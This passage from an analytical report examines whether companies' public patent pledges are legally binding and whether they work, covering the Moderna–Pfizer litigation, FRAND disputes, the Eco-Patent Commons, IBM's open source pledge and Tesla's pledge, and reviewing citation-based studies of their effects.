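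A start-up that built a factory because of Moderna's announcement would have had a better case on reliance. It would still have had to explain why it ignored the warning against undue reliance.

### Contreras's objection

Contreras (2024), in *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, welcomed the finding that the pledge had legal force but thought the judge gave the standard notice far too much weight. He argued that Moderna almost certainly did not consider the notice when it made the pledge, and that the court should have let the pledge run until May 2023. He feared that other companies would feel free to revoke pledges on which whole industries depend.

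His point about the notice's origin is a good one, but the judge knew the origin and asked how a manufacturer would read the page. Someone who reads "neither promises nor guarantees" under a promise has at least a reason to call the company. The practical worry seems more serious, because listed American companies routinely attach these notices and many of them could make the same argument. AI developers that sell shares to the public will have the same reason to use the notice, and a promise to share profits is clearly a statement about the future.

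Contreras also thought that reliance should have been easy to prove. He wrote that Pfizer would have made the vaccine anyway, but would have charged a different price if it had expected to pay Moderna a royalty. This may be true of later sales, but it is less convincing for the first British orders. The companies had agreed on 30 million doses in July 2020, before the pledge, and Pfizer signed further supply agreements with the government on 12 October, four days after it.

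Under the English ruling, Moderna faced no legal penalty for changing its mind after March 2022, so pL in the condition G ≤ pL + R was zero. Moderna also kept R down by preserving the promise for the poorest countries, making no claim for infringements before the update, and asking for money without trying to take the rival vaccine off the market.

### The dispute since the ruling

A German court reached the same result on the pledge. On 5 March 2025, the Landgericht Düsseldorf, a regional court, ruled that Moderna had revoked its permission with the statement of 7 March 2022, according to the court's press release, *Patentkammer gibt Klage von Moderna gegen Pfizer/BioNTech statt* (2025). The judges held Pfizer and BioNTech liable for damages and ordered them to disclose their prices and profits. The ruling was open to appeal. It fits the prediction that German judges might treat an informal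 pledge as simple consent, which the owner can end at will.

A different English judge, Mr Justice Meade, separately decided whether Moderna's patents were valid on the same day in July 2024 as the pledge ruling. He upheld one patent, EP 949, and found that the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine infringed it, but struck down the other, EP 565. The Court of Appeal held a hearing on Meade's order in July 2025 (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Pfizer Ltd and others v ModernaTX*, 2025). It upheld EP 949 on 1 August (Big Molecule Watch, *UK Court of Appeal Upholds Moderna mRNA Patent Against Pfizer/BioNTech*, 2025). The UK Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal on 8 December (*BioNTech Manufacturing GmbH and another v ModernaTX Inc and others*, 2025).

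None of these appeals reopened the pledge ruling. Klos (2025) reported in JUVE Patent that the British trial over the pledge had ended. Moderna can therefore seek damages in Britain for sales after the update.

Moderna's patents have done less well elsewhere. Klos reported that a Dutch court had revoked the Dutch part of EP 949, and that an appeal was pending. In the European Patent Office's *T 0201/24 (Coronavirus vaccine/MODERNA)* (2026), an appeal board dismissed Moderna's attempt to save EP 565. The office scheduled an appeal hearing on EP 949 for September 2026, and Klos expected the higher court in Düsseldorf to wait for the outcome. In the United States, the patent office's appeal board rejected all the challenged claims in two other Moderna patents in March 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *USPTO Finds Claims of Two of Moderna’s mRNA Patents Unpatentable* (2025). The pledge matters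 only where a patent survives, so the money at stake for the 14 disputed months is still unsettled.

### Promises that did bind

American courts have enforced other promises about patents. Kesan and Hayes (2014), in *FRAND's Forever*, reviewed the disputes over FRAND commitments, which standards bodies typically require from their members before adopting a standard.

Motorola had made these promises for patents on video coding and Wi-Fi. In May 2012 it won an order from a German court that would have stopped Microsoft from selling the Xbox 360 and Windows 7 in Germany. Microsoft had already sued in the United States, claiming that Motorola had breached its promise to the standards bodies. Motorola had not made the promise to Microsoft, but the American courts allowed the suit because the promise was a contract meant to benefit companies that used the standards. In September 2012, in *Microsoft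 v. Motorola*, a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept Motorola from enforcing the German ruling while the American case continued. A jury later found Motorola in breach and awarded Microsoft about $14.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the award in 2015.

The appeals judges remarked that German courts, unlike some American ones, did not read FRAND commitments as contracts that outsiders could enforce. The difference between countries can therefore favour either side. German law more readily accepts pledges made without consideration, but at that time it gave users of a standard less help.

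Motorola's promise, unlike Moderna's, was made at the request of an identified organization, which in return put Motorola's patents into a standard that every manufacturer then had to use. Microsoft could rely on that exchange without having to show that it had made its own exchange with Motorola.

In the 2013 case *Organic Seed Growers and Trade v. Monsanto*, organic farmers feared that pollen or stray seed from Monsanto's patented, genetically modified crops would contaminate their fields and expose them to a lawsuit. Monsanto had stated on its website that it was not its policy to enforce its patents over trace amounts that got into a field by accident. Maracke and Metzger found it hard to predict whether a judge would treat such a statement as a promise or only as a description of policy.

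The farmers sued to have the patents declared invalid or not infringed, and Monsanto's lawyers repeated the assurance in court to show that there was no dispute. The appeals court agreed and dismissed the case, but held that the assurance was now binding for traces of up to about one percent. It applied judicial estoppel, under which a party that wins by taking one position in court cannot later take the opposite one.

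Judicial estoppel deals directly with time inconsistency. Monsanto's promise had ended the case, and the court would not let the company keep that benefit and drop the promise. An AI developer that promised to share its profits in order to win a lawsuit might be bound in the same way, but judicial estoppel would not apply if it made the same promise at a conference.

### Presuming that the market relied

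Users who never thought about a pledge are the hardest to protect. *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* (Contreras, 2015) proposes a remedy borrowed from securities law. An investor who loses money on a fraud doesn't have to prove that he read the false statement, because courts presume that the market price reflected it and that he relied on the price. Contreras would add a similar presumption of reliance to promissory estoppel. Anyone in the relevant market could then enforce a public pledge, unless the patent owner showed that that user had knowingly rejected it. The pledge would also bind later buyers of the patent.

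This would have changed part of the Moderna case. Pfizer and BioNTech knew of the pledge and had not rejected it, so admitting that they had not relied on it might no longer have defeated their argument. But the presumption replaces only proof of reliance, and a court must still find a commitment. A judge who read the notice as Richards did could still have found that Moderna had made no commitment, or had reserved the right to stop.

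The comparison with share prices is also imperfect. Traders react to news within minutes, so it is reasonable to assume that prices reflect it. No similar process informs every manufacturer of a patent pledge, and some will have designed their products without considering it. Letting those manufacturers enforce the pledge would give them a benefit they never counted on. Chisum's objection to the waiver argument applies here as well, since the reliance requirement would have almost no effect.

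If any firm in a market can enforce a pledge, L rises for the company that makes it, and some companies would probably respond by saying less or adding more disclaimers. Whether the public would gain depends on how many of the lost pledges were worth having. Contreras argues that an unenforceable pledge gives users false confidence, and Moderna's example supports him.

Kesan and Hayes would instead treat a FRAND commitment like a right of way over land, which remains in force when the land is sold. The commitment would then bind anyone who bought the patent. But their theory is about standards, and a pledge has to be binding before it can pass to a new owner.

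Contreras has also proposed a public registry that would record the exact text and date of each pledge and the patents it covers. Buyers of a patent could no longer claim they didn't know about the pledge, and a company that revoked its pledge would have to do so publicly. The database he started, now at the University of Copenhagen, does some of this, but scholars compile it and its entries don't bind anyone.

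A registry would help most with old pledges, whose web pages vanish or change. It would help less in disputes like Moderna's, where nobody disagreed about the wording or the date, and an entry would have included the notice along with the promise. A voluntary registry would also attract mainly companies that already meant to keep their word, and a compulsory one might discourage companies from making informal pledges at all.

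### A checklist

The cases suggest what to look for in a promise. The wording matters most:

- **Binding language.** IBM wrote that it "hereby commits" not to assert its patents, and the Open Web Foundation's standard text adds that the promise "is intended to be binding". A description of present policy or intentions is much weaker.
- **No disclaimer elsewhere on the page.** A company that uses a forward-looking statements notice can exclude the promise from it in one sentence.
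- **An end date that a stranger could work out.** Moderna could have named the WHO's declaration.
- **A rule for revocation.** The promise is strongest if it is irrevocable. Failing that, Maracke and Metzger suggested that the company publish the revocation clearly, allow a grace period and send a final notice before it sues.
- **A duty on successors.** Google's pledge to open source developers requires anyone who buys the patents to agree in writing to honour it and to pass on the same duty.
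- **Something asked in return.** A condition that costs the user something can supply the consideration that American contract law requires.

The facts matter as well:

- **The user knew of the promise and changed its plans because of it.** Dated board papers that mention the pledge before an investment would have been worth more to Pfizer and BioNTech than the testimony of a retired chief justice.
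- **Someone identifiable asked for the promise.** A standards body, a regulator or a court can say what it gave in exchange and can complain if the company goes back on its word.
- **The company has already taken its benefit.** This was decisive against Monsanto.
- **The user asked for a signed agreement.** The lawyers vom Feld and Kücking (2025), in *Patent pledges in global crises*, drew from the Düsseldorf ruling the lesson that it is risky to rely solely on informal public declarations. A user who writes to the company will either get a contract or learn early that the pledge is worth less than it seemed.

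## How pledges end, and how often

Moderna ended its pledge for richer countries in a dated public statement, so judges could work out exactly what it had done. Other pledges stop protecting people with less public notice, sometimes without anyone breaking a promise.

### Five kinds of ending

Revocation means that whoever made a promise openly withdraws it. Anyone can compare the new statement with the old one, so revocation probably damages a company's reputation more than any other way a pledge can end.

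A pledged patent lapses when it expires, a patent office rejects it, or its owner stops paying renewal fees. Users lose nothing, because anyone may then use the invention, including people who never met the conditions of the pledge.

A condition can end a pledge for one user without ending it for others. Defensive termination works this way, and Tesla's good-faith clause is a broad version of it. An early catalogue of 58 pledges on the legal website infojustice includes other versions. IBM's 2005 promise ends for anyone who files a lawsuit asserting patents or other intellectual property against open source software, whoever wrote the software. The software company Red Hat can suspend its 2002 promise only for people who sue Red Hat itself over software patents.

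Some pledges have a stated term and end on a date that the company announced at the start.

Finally, a pledge can end when the patent is sold, because the promise may not bind the next owner, as the Mannheim case of 2010 showed. Contreras noted that a company selling a patent to a firm that buys patents to sue typically makes the buyer promise not to sue the seller. The people who relied on the seller's pledge are not party to that deal. Microsoft addressed the problem in 2012 by promising to transfer patents needed for industry standards only to buyers who accepted the same commitments Microsoft had made.

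Companies can also change a pledge without ending it. Blackboard, which sells educational software, made a pledge in 2007 that covered one patent and seven applications. Its 2010 version covered three patents but included defensive termination, which the catalogue does not list for the 2007 version. Nokia's 2005 pledge covered the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as it existed on 25 May of that year, and Nokia reserved the right to exclude new functions in later versions. Programmers keep adding functions, so a pledge like this can come to cover less and less of the software people use.

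### Limits of time and purpose

Toyota's 2015 offer covered nearly 5,700 patents on hydrogen fuel cells. Contreras saw it as a direct response to Tesla's 2014 pledge, since Toyota led in fuel cells and wanted a market for them. The offer allowed free use of the vehicle patents only until the end of 2020.

A fixed end date makes a promise easier to keep. Toyota had to forgo royalties for at most six years, while the market was still young, and it could start charging afterwards without breaking its promise.

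That limit puts users' investments at risk. Suppose a parts maker started work in January 2015, needed two years to design a fuel-cell component and build a production line, and then needed ten years of sales to recover its investment. Only four of those ten years would have been royalty-free. For the other six, with the production line already built, it would have depended on whatever terms Toyota chose to offer, and a company that foresees this will invest less.

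Toyota later made a larger offer, again free of royalties, covering almost 24,000 patents on vehicle electrification, according to Broderick's *Electric vehicle patent pledges*. A new offer can replace one that is running out, but nobody investing in 2015 could have counted on Toyota making one.

The Open COVID Pledge limited what people could use the technology for. Its organizers launched it in April 2020, calling on organizations around the world to make their patents and copyrights freely available for fighting the pandemic. *Exploring the Open COVID Pledge in the fight against COVID-19* (Antonelli, Leone and Ricci, 2021) describes two ways to take part. A "pledgor" legally committed to license some of its intellectual property, while a "supporter" only endorsed the effort. Pledgors included Facebook, Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon.

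The basic licence was worldwide and royalty-free, and users could not pass it on to others. It applied "solely for the purpose of diagnosing, preventing, containing, and treating COVID-19". A limit on purpose can end a user's protection before the licence expires. For example, a hospital that used a patented tracking system for COVID-19 would need a new licence to use it for influenza.

The pledge's website featured 22 patents from nine owners. Antonelli and colleagues found that the pledged technologies were mostly for searching information in real time and detecting the spread of the virus. Much of this technology has other uses, so the owners could help in the emergency and still charge for those other uses. There are no known reports of a pledgor withdrawing early.

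### The Eco-Patent Commons

Researchers have followed one shared pledge, the Eco-Patent Commons, from launch to closure. It was a patent commons, a set of pledged patents that anyone may use under common terms while the owners keep title. Its history comes mainly from Contreras, Hall and Helmers (2018), in *Green Technology Diffusion*.

IBM developed the idea in the mid-2000s. Large companies hold many patents on environmentally useful inventions outside their main business, and IBM thought they could open these to the public at little cost. IBM launched the commons in January 2008 with Nokia, Pitney Bowes and Sony, and nine more companies had joined by July 2011.

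The 13 companies pledged 248 patents on 94 inventions. One invention can have several patents because a company needs a separate one in each country or region. IBM, Bosch, Xerox and DuPont contributed 77 of the 94 inventions, including IBM's recyclable cardboard packaging and DuPont's method for detecting pollution with a glowing microorganism.

Each company irrevocably promised not to assert its pledged patents, or their foreign counterparts, against any product or process that saved natural resources, cut waste or pollution, or had some other environmental benefit. A company that left the commons remained bound. The main exception was defensive termination, under which a member lost its protection if it asserted an environmental patent against the pledging company, and an outsider lost it if it asserted any patent against that company.

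DuPont and Hitachi left the commons in 2013, when the Environmental Law Institute took over its administration from the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. IBM, which had left the council, apparently arranged the transfer. Under the rules, the 12 inventions from DuPont and Hitachi stayed pledged. Nobody had contributed a patent since 2011, and the commons closed in 2016, but the companies' promises remained in force.

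A promise still in force may be hard to use if nobody can find its terms. Contreras and colleagues searched web archives for old copies of the patent list, but every version they found was current only to May 2011, before Hitachi joined. They therefore could not tell whether the public website had ever listed Hitachi's patent.

### What became of the patents

By July 2017 most of the pledged patents were no longer in force. The figures leave out the last four inventions, from Hewlett-Packard and Hitachi.

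| Status in July 2017 | All 236 patents | The 90 priority patents |
|---|---|---|
| In force or pending | 27 (11%) | 17 (19%) |
| Ended through unpaid fees | 90 (38%) | 29 (32%) |
| Expired at the end of the term | 61 (26%) | 30 (33%) |
| Rejected or withdrawn | 42 (18%) | 14 (16%) |
| No usable status | 16 (7%) | 0 |

Of the priority patents, 81% had expired, been rejected or withdrawn, or had unpaid fees. Expiry and unpaid fees each accounted for about a third of them. The study's summary gives the total as 82% (26% expired, 18% rejected or withdrawn and 38% with unpaid fees), but the study's table shows that these percentages are for all 236 patents.

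Contreras and colleagues took the lapses to mean that most companies did not value the commons enough to keep their patents in force. That seems right, but a lapse does not break a pledge. An owner who stops paying the fees gives the public more than the pledge did, because the pledge's conditions end with the patent. Only the owner benefits from keeping a pledged patent in force, mainly because it can still use the patent against someone who sues. Keeping a US patent in force cost a large company $1,600 about four years after the grant and $7,400 about twelve years after.

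Some companies did pay to keep their pledged patents in force. Fuji Xerox maintained a patent on treating wastewater in four of the five places where it had applied. Others pledged patents that were close to expiring. Xerox's patent on extracting contaminants from soil had five counterparts, four of which had expired before the pledge. The last expired less than a year and a half after the pledge, with no fees due in the meantime.

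### Whether the commons spread the inventions

The companies hoped that other inventors would build on their patents. To test whether they did, Contreras and colleagues used forward citations (references to a patent in later patents) as a rough measure of follow-on invention.

They matched the 90 pledged inventions with 94 control inventions of similar age, in the same technical field and from the same patent offices. They then used a method called difference-in-differences. If E is the average number of citations to pledged patents and C the average for the controls, the estimated effect of pledging is

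(E after − E before) − (C after − C before).

The control group matters because patents attract fewer citations as they age. If citations to the pledged patents fell from 3 a year to 2 while citations to the controls fell from 5 to 4, the estimated effect of the pledge would be zero. Without the control group, the same drop might make the pledge look harmful.

By 2017 the pledged inventions had received an average of 14.9 citations, compared with 28.9 for the controls. The gap had opened before the companies made their pledges. Judging by Hall and Helmers's earlier study, the companies had not chosen their worst patents to pledge, but other companies' patents in the same fields attracted more interest.

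The most detailed estimate allows for the way citations rise and fall with age. In simplified form, the number of citations a patent receives s years after filing is proportional to

(1 + a + d) · e^(−b₁s) · (1 − e^(−b₂s)).

Here, a is the gap between pledged and control patents, and d is any further change after the pledge. The first exponential describes a patent becoming obsolete, and the last bracket describes knowledge of it spreading. The estimates for b₁ and b₂ were about 0.05 and 0.5 a year, so citations peaked ln(1 + b₂/b₁)/b₂, or about 4.8 years, after filing. The pledged patents received about 25% fewer citations than the controls (a was about −0.25), and pledging did not change this gap (d was about zero). A cruder model gave a gap of about half, which may have widened after the pledge, but that change was only marginally significant. Leaving out citations added by patent examiners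 gave similar results.

A factory that adopted a pledged method without patenting anything would not appear in the citation data. Defensive termination might also reduce citations, because users who can't safely enforce their own patents have less reason to apply for them. So the study found no sign that the commons spread the inventions, but it cannot rule out uses that produced no citations.

### What the participants said

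Contreras interviewed representatives of seven member companies and people from the two organizations that had run the commons. Environmental and social responsibility departments had usually pushed to join, and several interviewees said their companies would probably not have joined if there had been a fee. Everyone agreed that the commons had no effective way to find out whether anybody used the patents. Its organizers had not asked users to register because they feared this would put them off. Without evidence of use, managers struggled to justify further effort, and the companies had no success stories to publicize.

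The website listed patents by company rather than by technology, and some of the numbers were wrong. Several interviewees also said that patents alone rarely teach people how to use a complex technology, and the commons offered no technical help.

Some members had hoped to help poorer countries. But a patent restricts use only in the places that granted it, and no low-income country had granted any of the pledged patents, so companies there could already use the inventions for free. One of IBM's patents covered cleaning semiconductor wafers with ozone, which is useful only to countries with chip factories.

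IBM had consulted the members about closing the commons, and nobody objected. Yet more than a year later, at least three of the seven company representatives did not know that it had closed.

The researchers also surveyed inventors whose patents cited a pledged patent after its owner had pledged it. They found 329 citing patents and kept the 141 in which the examiner had not added the citation. They could contact 71 of the 271 inventors on these patents, and ten responded. Five knew about the citation, but none knew that the cited patent belonged to the commons.

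Ten is a very small sample, and all ten worked for Bosch, IBM, DuPont or Xerox, the four largest contributors to the commons. Some may have been citing their own employer's patents, which they could use anyway. But if these inventors had not heard of the pledge, a small company elsewhere probably had not either.

The study describes no member that revoked its pledge or sued over a pledged patent. This good record was easy to achieve because the companies had chosen patents outside their main business, so G, the gain from breaking the promise, was close to zero from the start. The commons shows that companies will keep an irrevocable promise they would gain almost nothing by breaking, even after they have lost interest in it.

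### IBM and TurboHercules

In 2010, critics accused IBM of breaking its 2005 promise not to assert 500 listed patents against open source software. The dispute concerned Hercules, an open source program that lets ordinary computers imitate IBM's mainframes, the large machines behind one of its most profitable businesses.

*IBM Denies Breaking Its Open-Source Promise* (Taft, 2010) describes a dispute between IBM and TurboHercules, a French company run by Roger Bowler, who had started the Hercules emulator. In July 2009 Bowler asked IBM to let customers run IBM's mainframe operating system on Hercules. IBM refused that November and accused Hercules of infringing its intellectual property. It later sent a list of 106 patents and 67 patent applications. Florian Mueller, a campaigner against software patents, pointed out that two of the 106 were among the 500 that IBM had pledged.

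IBM first answered that it had not explicitly claimed that TurboHercules had violated the patents. It then said that the pledge applied to "qualified" open source individuals or companies. IBM doubted whether TurboHercules qualified, because the company was a member of organizations that competitors such as Microsoft had founded and funded.

The second answer is hard to reconcile with the original announcement. IBM (2005) offered the pledge to "any individual, community, or company" working on or using software that met the standard definition of open source. The formal terms don't depend on a user's motives or allies. They exclude anyone who files an intellectual property suit against open source software, but TurboHercules had only complained to competition authorities.

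Within days IBM retreated from that position. Daniel Frye, an IBM vice president, wrote to the Linux Foundation, which supports the development of Linux, that IBM stood by the pledge and would not sue over the use of the 500 patents in any open source software. But Computerworld reported only that he had "seemingly" ruled out using them against TurboHercules.

Whether IBM broke its promise depends on what it means to "assert" a patent. IBM had promised not to assert the patents, which is broader than Frye's assurance that it would not sue. A company can use a patent to frighten a competitor without suing, and CCIA, a trade association to which TurboHercules belonged, accused IBM of rattling its "patent sabers". But *Why I Believe IBM is Free to Sue The Pants Off TurboHercules*, a post from the legal website Groklaw, argued that TurboHercules had put itself outside the pledge and that IBM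 had sued nobody. IBM seems to have gone against its promise by listing the two patents, and to have corrected this when people noticed.

IBM gave up very little by keeping its promise. Mueller put its yearly income from mainframe software at about $25 billion, so it had a strong reason to keep Hercules away from its customers. But it could still have sued over the other 104 patents on the list. Using the two pledged patents would have added almost nothing to the threat and would have angered the open source programmers on whom its Linux business depended. TurboHercules got little from the pledge, because a promise about specific patents protects a user only if the owner has no others that cover the same product.

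TurboHercules said on 3 August 2011 that it was no longer pursuing its complaint to the European Commission (Burt 2011, *Neon, TurboHercules, T3 Drop EU Complaints Against IBM*). Seven weeks later the Commission closed its investigation into whether IBM unfairly tied its mainframes to their operating system (Steinhauser 2011, *IBM offers concession in EU antitrust case*). There is no known lawsuit by IBM over the two pledged patents.

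### How often companies revoke pledges

No count of revoked pledges has been found either. The most likely source is the public database that Contreras started. According to Contreras, each entry lists the company, the date, a summary of the terms, a description of the patents and a link to the statement. The compilers also save a copy of the statement in case the original changes or disappears. None of these fields records whether the company kept its promise.

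The earlier catalogue of 58 pledges has the same gap, though its compilers noted that they had no indication whether IBM had followed through on two announcements from September 2006. One was about opening more than 100 business-method patents to the public, and the other was about letting outsiders review the company's patent applications. Jonas Ehrnsperger, who classified pledges with Frank Tietze, published a set of 48 statements drawn from material that Contreras had provided, but it too contains only the announcements.

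That leaves individual cases.

| Pledge | Main terms | What happened | Kind of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2005 | 500 listed patents, for open source software | IBM listed two of them in a 2010 dispute, then reaffirmed the pledge | None |
| Blackboard, 2007 | Open source and home-grown software | New version in 2010 with more patents and defensive termination | Changed terms |
| Eco-Patent Commons, 2008 | Irrevocable, for environmental uses | Organization closed in 2016; about four-fifths of the patents had ended by July 2017 | Lapse |
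| Tesla, 2014 | Users must act in good faith | Tesla sued CAP-XX in 2023; the parties settled | Probably a triggered condition |
| Toyota, 2015 | Free use of fuel-cell vehicle patents until the end of 2020 | Toyota later made a larger offer covering electrification | Stated term |
| Moderna, 2020 | COVID-19 vaccines "while the pandemic continues" | Withdrawn in 2022 outside 92 countries | Revocation |
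| Open COVID Pledge, 2020 | Free licence for fighting COVID-19 only | No early withdrawal found | Limited by purpose |

These cases show that a company can revoke a pledge openly and win in court, as Moderna did, and that a pledge can end, or fail to help a user, without being revoked. They can't show how often either happens, because they aren't a random sample. We know about them because lawyers, journalists or researchers took an interest in them.

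Disputes that reach court are especially unrepresentative. A dispute gets there only if someone wants the technology, the patent owner wants to stop them or be paid, and both think the money is worth a lawsuit. Moderna and Pfizer, for example, were fighting over one of the best-selling products in the history of medicine. A company that lets hundreds of people use its patents for ten years makes no news, so court cases make pledges seem to fail more often than they do.

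The known cases could also miss many failures, because some would never appear in a law report. A small company that receives a demand for royalties may pay, sign a confidentiality agreement and never mention the pledge. Another may drop its product after a threatening letter. A company that made a pledge may delete the old web page containing it when nobody is reading it.

Even a complete count of revoked pledges could mislead people about large promises. Suppose, hypothetically, that 290 of 300 pledges cost their owners almost nothing, the other ten cost them a great deal, and companies revoked five of those ten. The overall revocation rate would be under 2%, but a start-up relying on one of the expensive pledges would have an even chance of losing its protection. A promise to share the profits of transformative AI would be expensive to keep, unlike the Eco-Patent Commons.

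Researchers could improve on this with the material they already have. They could compare each saved statement with the company's current website, check patent registers for sales and lapses, and search court records for the pledged patents. This would find most open revocations, but it would miss private demands for payment unless users were willing to talk about them. They would also need to estimate what each pledge was costing its owner at the time, because keeping an inexpensive pledge is little evidence that a company would keep an expensive one.

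## What patent pledges achieved

A company can keep its patent pledge without anybody benefiting. The Eco-Patent Commons may be an example, since Contreras and colleagues found no sign that it spread the pledged inventions. Start-ups released more open source products in markets where IBM had pledged more patents, but other companies' inventors cited IBM's pledged patents less often. Tesla's pledge may have changed what kinds of inventions followed, but nobody has shown that it increased their number.

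### How the comparisons work

Contreras and colleagues studied the Eco-Patent Commons using difference-in-differences, a method that works best when each pledged patent has a close match, ideally one from the same year and technical field with a similar number of claims (the numbered statements that define what a patent covers). Even with close matches, the result can depend on whether the researcher measures changes in citations as counts or as percentages.

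Suppose the figures, invented for illustration, look like this:

| | Citations per patent, three years before | Citations per patent, three years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledged patents | 4 | 2 | −2 (−50%) |
| Matched controls | 8 | 5 | −3 (−37.5%) |

Pledged patents lost 2 citations each and the controls lost 3, so the estimated effect of pledging is 1 extra citation per patent. But comparing percentage declines gives the opposite result. If the pledged patents had declined at the same rate as the controls, they would have kept 62.5% of their 4 citations, or 2.5. They kept 2, which is 20% less.

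Neither calculation contains a mistake. They differ because the pledged patents started with half as many citations as the controls, and the researcher has to guess whether a little-cited patent would normally lose the same number of citations as a well-cited one or the same share. Choosing controls with similar earlier citations would avoid the problem. The problem matters here because companies have tended to pledge patents that attract few citations.

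The method also assumes parallel trends, meaning the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without the pledge. Researchers check this by looking at the gap in the years before the pledge. If it was already widening, the estimated effect of the pledge will include a change that began without it.

Another reason to use controls is that citation numbers depend on more than a patent's age. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018) found in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* that earlier publication alone sped up later citations.

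### IBM's pledge and open source start-ups

Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman (2016), in *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy*, studied product releases rather than citations. They used press releases to find the new products that each American packaged-software start-up issued under an open source licence. They then sorted IBM's pledged patents into the same narrow software markets by technical class and keywords, and added up the patents' claims in each market.

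If IBM's pledge helped, the number of new open source products should have risen most in the markets where IBM had pledged the most patent claims. A 10% increase in pledged claims was associated with a 1% to 3% increase in the rate of new open source products.

The effect was larger in markets where inventions build heavily on one another. In markets at the 10th percentile on that measure, the same 10% increase in claims added 0.6% to 1.3%, and at the 90th percentile it added 4.0% to 5.5%. The effect was also larger where a few companies owned most of the patents. This fits Wen and colleagues' explanation that IBM's promise helped most where patents had been the biggest obstacle for start-ups. A start-up facing many overlapping patents owned by other companies has to invent around them, pay for licences or risk a lawsuit. Large companies can trade licences with each other, but a small open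 source firm usually has no patents to trade.

Two checks make the result more believable. The effect did not appear before March 2003, when the software company SCO sued IBM for $1 billion, claiming that IBM had copied its Unix code into Linux. Start-ups also did not release more products under ordinary commercial licences in the same markets. IBM's promise did not cover those products, but a general boom in these markets would have increased releases of them too. A boom limited to open source software could have produced the result without showing up in the second check, but it would have had to occur mainly in the markets with the densest and most concentrated patents.

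Wen and colleagues do not try to isolate the effect of the patent pledge, and their study could not do so. IBM countersued SCO in August 2003 and promised in August 2004 not to assert its patents against the Linux kernel, so the 1% to 3% measures the effect of IBM's support for open source as a whole. The expensive court case probably reassured start-ups more than a list of pledged patents could. Wen and colleagues also argue that IBM would have lost its standing with programmers if it had sued over patents it had not pledged, so start-ups may have felt safer from those patents too.

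### Citations to IBM's patents

The citation data are less favourable. *Open(ing) IP* (2017), a working paper on the same pledge, reports that the average yearly citation rate fell by 24% afterwards and that citations from inventors outside IBM fell by 27%.

Yoshioka-Kobayashi, Segawa and Watanabe (2018), in *Share patents, and they shall be given you*, counted IBM's citations to its own patents separately from citations by others. They started with 498 of the pledged patents and found matching controls for 448. The controls were other IBM patents with the same application year, the same combination of technical classes and the closest number of claims. Because all the patents were IBM's, the company's reputation could not explain any difference between the pledged patents and the controls. They drew eight different sets of controls to see how much the choice affected the results.

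The table shows the range of estimates across the eight sets, in citations per patent, compared with 2002–04.

| Application year of the citing patent | Citations by IBM | Citations by others |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–08 | +0.9 to +1.1 | −1.1 to −0.5 |
| 2009–11 | +0.3 to +0.5 | −0.5 to +0.1 |
| 2012–14 | −0.5 to −0.3 | −1.1 to −0.1 |

IBM built more on the patents it had opened, by about one citation per patent at first, but the effect then faded and reversed. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the pledge had no significant effect on outsiders. This is slightly too favorable to the pledge, because the fall in outside citations in 2006–08 is significant at the 5% level in four of the eight comparisons, and none shows a rise. The pledged patents had also attracted fewer citations before 2005, so the problem with numbers and percentages applies here.

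They suggest that IBM learned from the people who used its patents. In 2009–11, IBM patents that cited a pledged patent referred to about 80% more patent owners than IBM patents that cited a control. But the difference was already 28% in 2002–04, before the pledge, so only the growth since then can count as evidence.

Some evidence suggests that weaker patents discourage their owners' research. ITIF (2021), an American think tank on technology policy, describes a study of 4,323 firms, some of whose patent protection weakened when closely related patents with earlier dates came to light. Those firms did 19% less follow-on research than a control group. IBM chose which patents to open and could pick ones it did not need to defend, so it is not surprising that its own research on them did not suffer.

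### A larger set of pledges

De Rassenfosse and Palangkaraya (2023), in *Do patent pledges accelerate innovation?*, studied 1,213 US patents that several companies pledged between 2005 and 2017. Citations to the patents increased after the pledges. The increase was larger for better patents and for those pledged on terms that are more open under Ehrnsperger and Tietze's classification.

The link between more open terms and larger increases is good evidence that the pledges caused at least some of the increase. If companies had merely pledged patents in fields that were about to grow, the terms should have made little difference. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a company that offers generous terms may also work harder to promote the technology.

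The sample is incomplete for at least one important company. It includes 184 Tesla patents, but Wang points out that 79 were published after the announcement. The remaining 105 are a quarter of the 420 eligible patents Tesla had published by then.

### Tesla's pledge

Wang compared Tesla with 70 other companies from 2009 to 2019. Fourteen came from the same industry or product market as Tesla, 12 were leading inventors in hydrogen technology and 48 belonged to the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies. Some companies fell into more than one group. Wang left out Toyota because it made its own pledge a few months after Tesla.

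One outcome was how closely later patents resembled the Tesla patents they cited. Patent offices label each patent with detailed technical codes, and the simplest measure divides the number of codes two patents share by the number that appear on either. For example, a patent with codes A, B and C and one with codes B, C, D and E share two of five codes, which gives 0.4. After the pledge, this measure rose by about 0.04 for Tesla relative to the other companies, and a second measure rose by 0.04 to 0.06. The increases passed the parallel-trends check for the same year and one year ahead, but the first measure failed it two years ahead.

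The effect on the number of citing patents is much less clear. A simple reading of the estimates shows a fall of about 15%, but they show a rise when only the patents Tesla had applied for before the announcement are counted. Both results fail the parallel-trends check, so Wang draws no conclusion from either.

Tesla also obtained many more patents after promising not to enforce them. Wang's estimate is a difference of 1.3 in natural logarithms, or about 3.7 times as many patents two years later (e^1.3 ≈ 3.7), although Wang reports it as an increase of about 130%. The margin of error runs from almost no change to more than ten times as many. The number of distinct inventions did not clearly change, so Tesla seems to have patented the same inventions in more countries. Wang interprets this as an attempt to extend the pledge's reach. The additional patents also gave Tesla more to enforce against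 anyone who broke the pledge's good-faith terms.

All these results depend on a single company, Tesla. It began building its first battery factory in 2014, and California had changed its clean-car credits shortly before. Anything else that set Tesla apart from the other 70 companies in those years would look like an effect of the pledge. Similarity might also have risen without the pledge, as more companies began to work on electric cars.

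### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict comes from what citations measure. A patent cites earlier patents for a legal reason, to show how the invention relates to what already existed. *Science Quality and the Value of Inventions* (2019) explains that American applicants must report every patent they know to be relevant, while European applicants need not cite any. *Fame and Obsolescence* (2016) adds that inventors, their attorneys and patent examiners all contribute citations, for different reasons.

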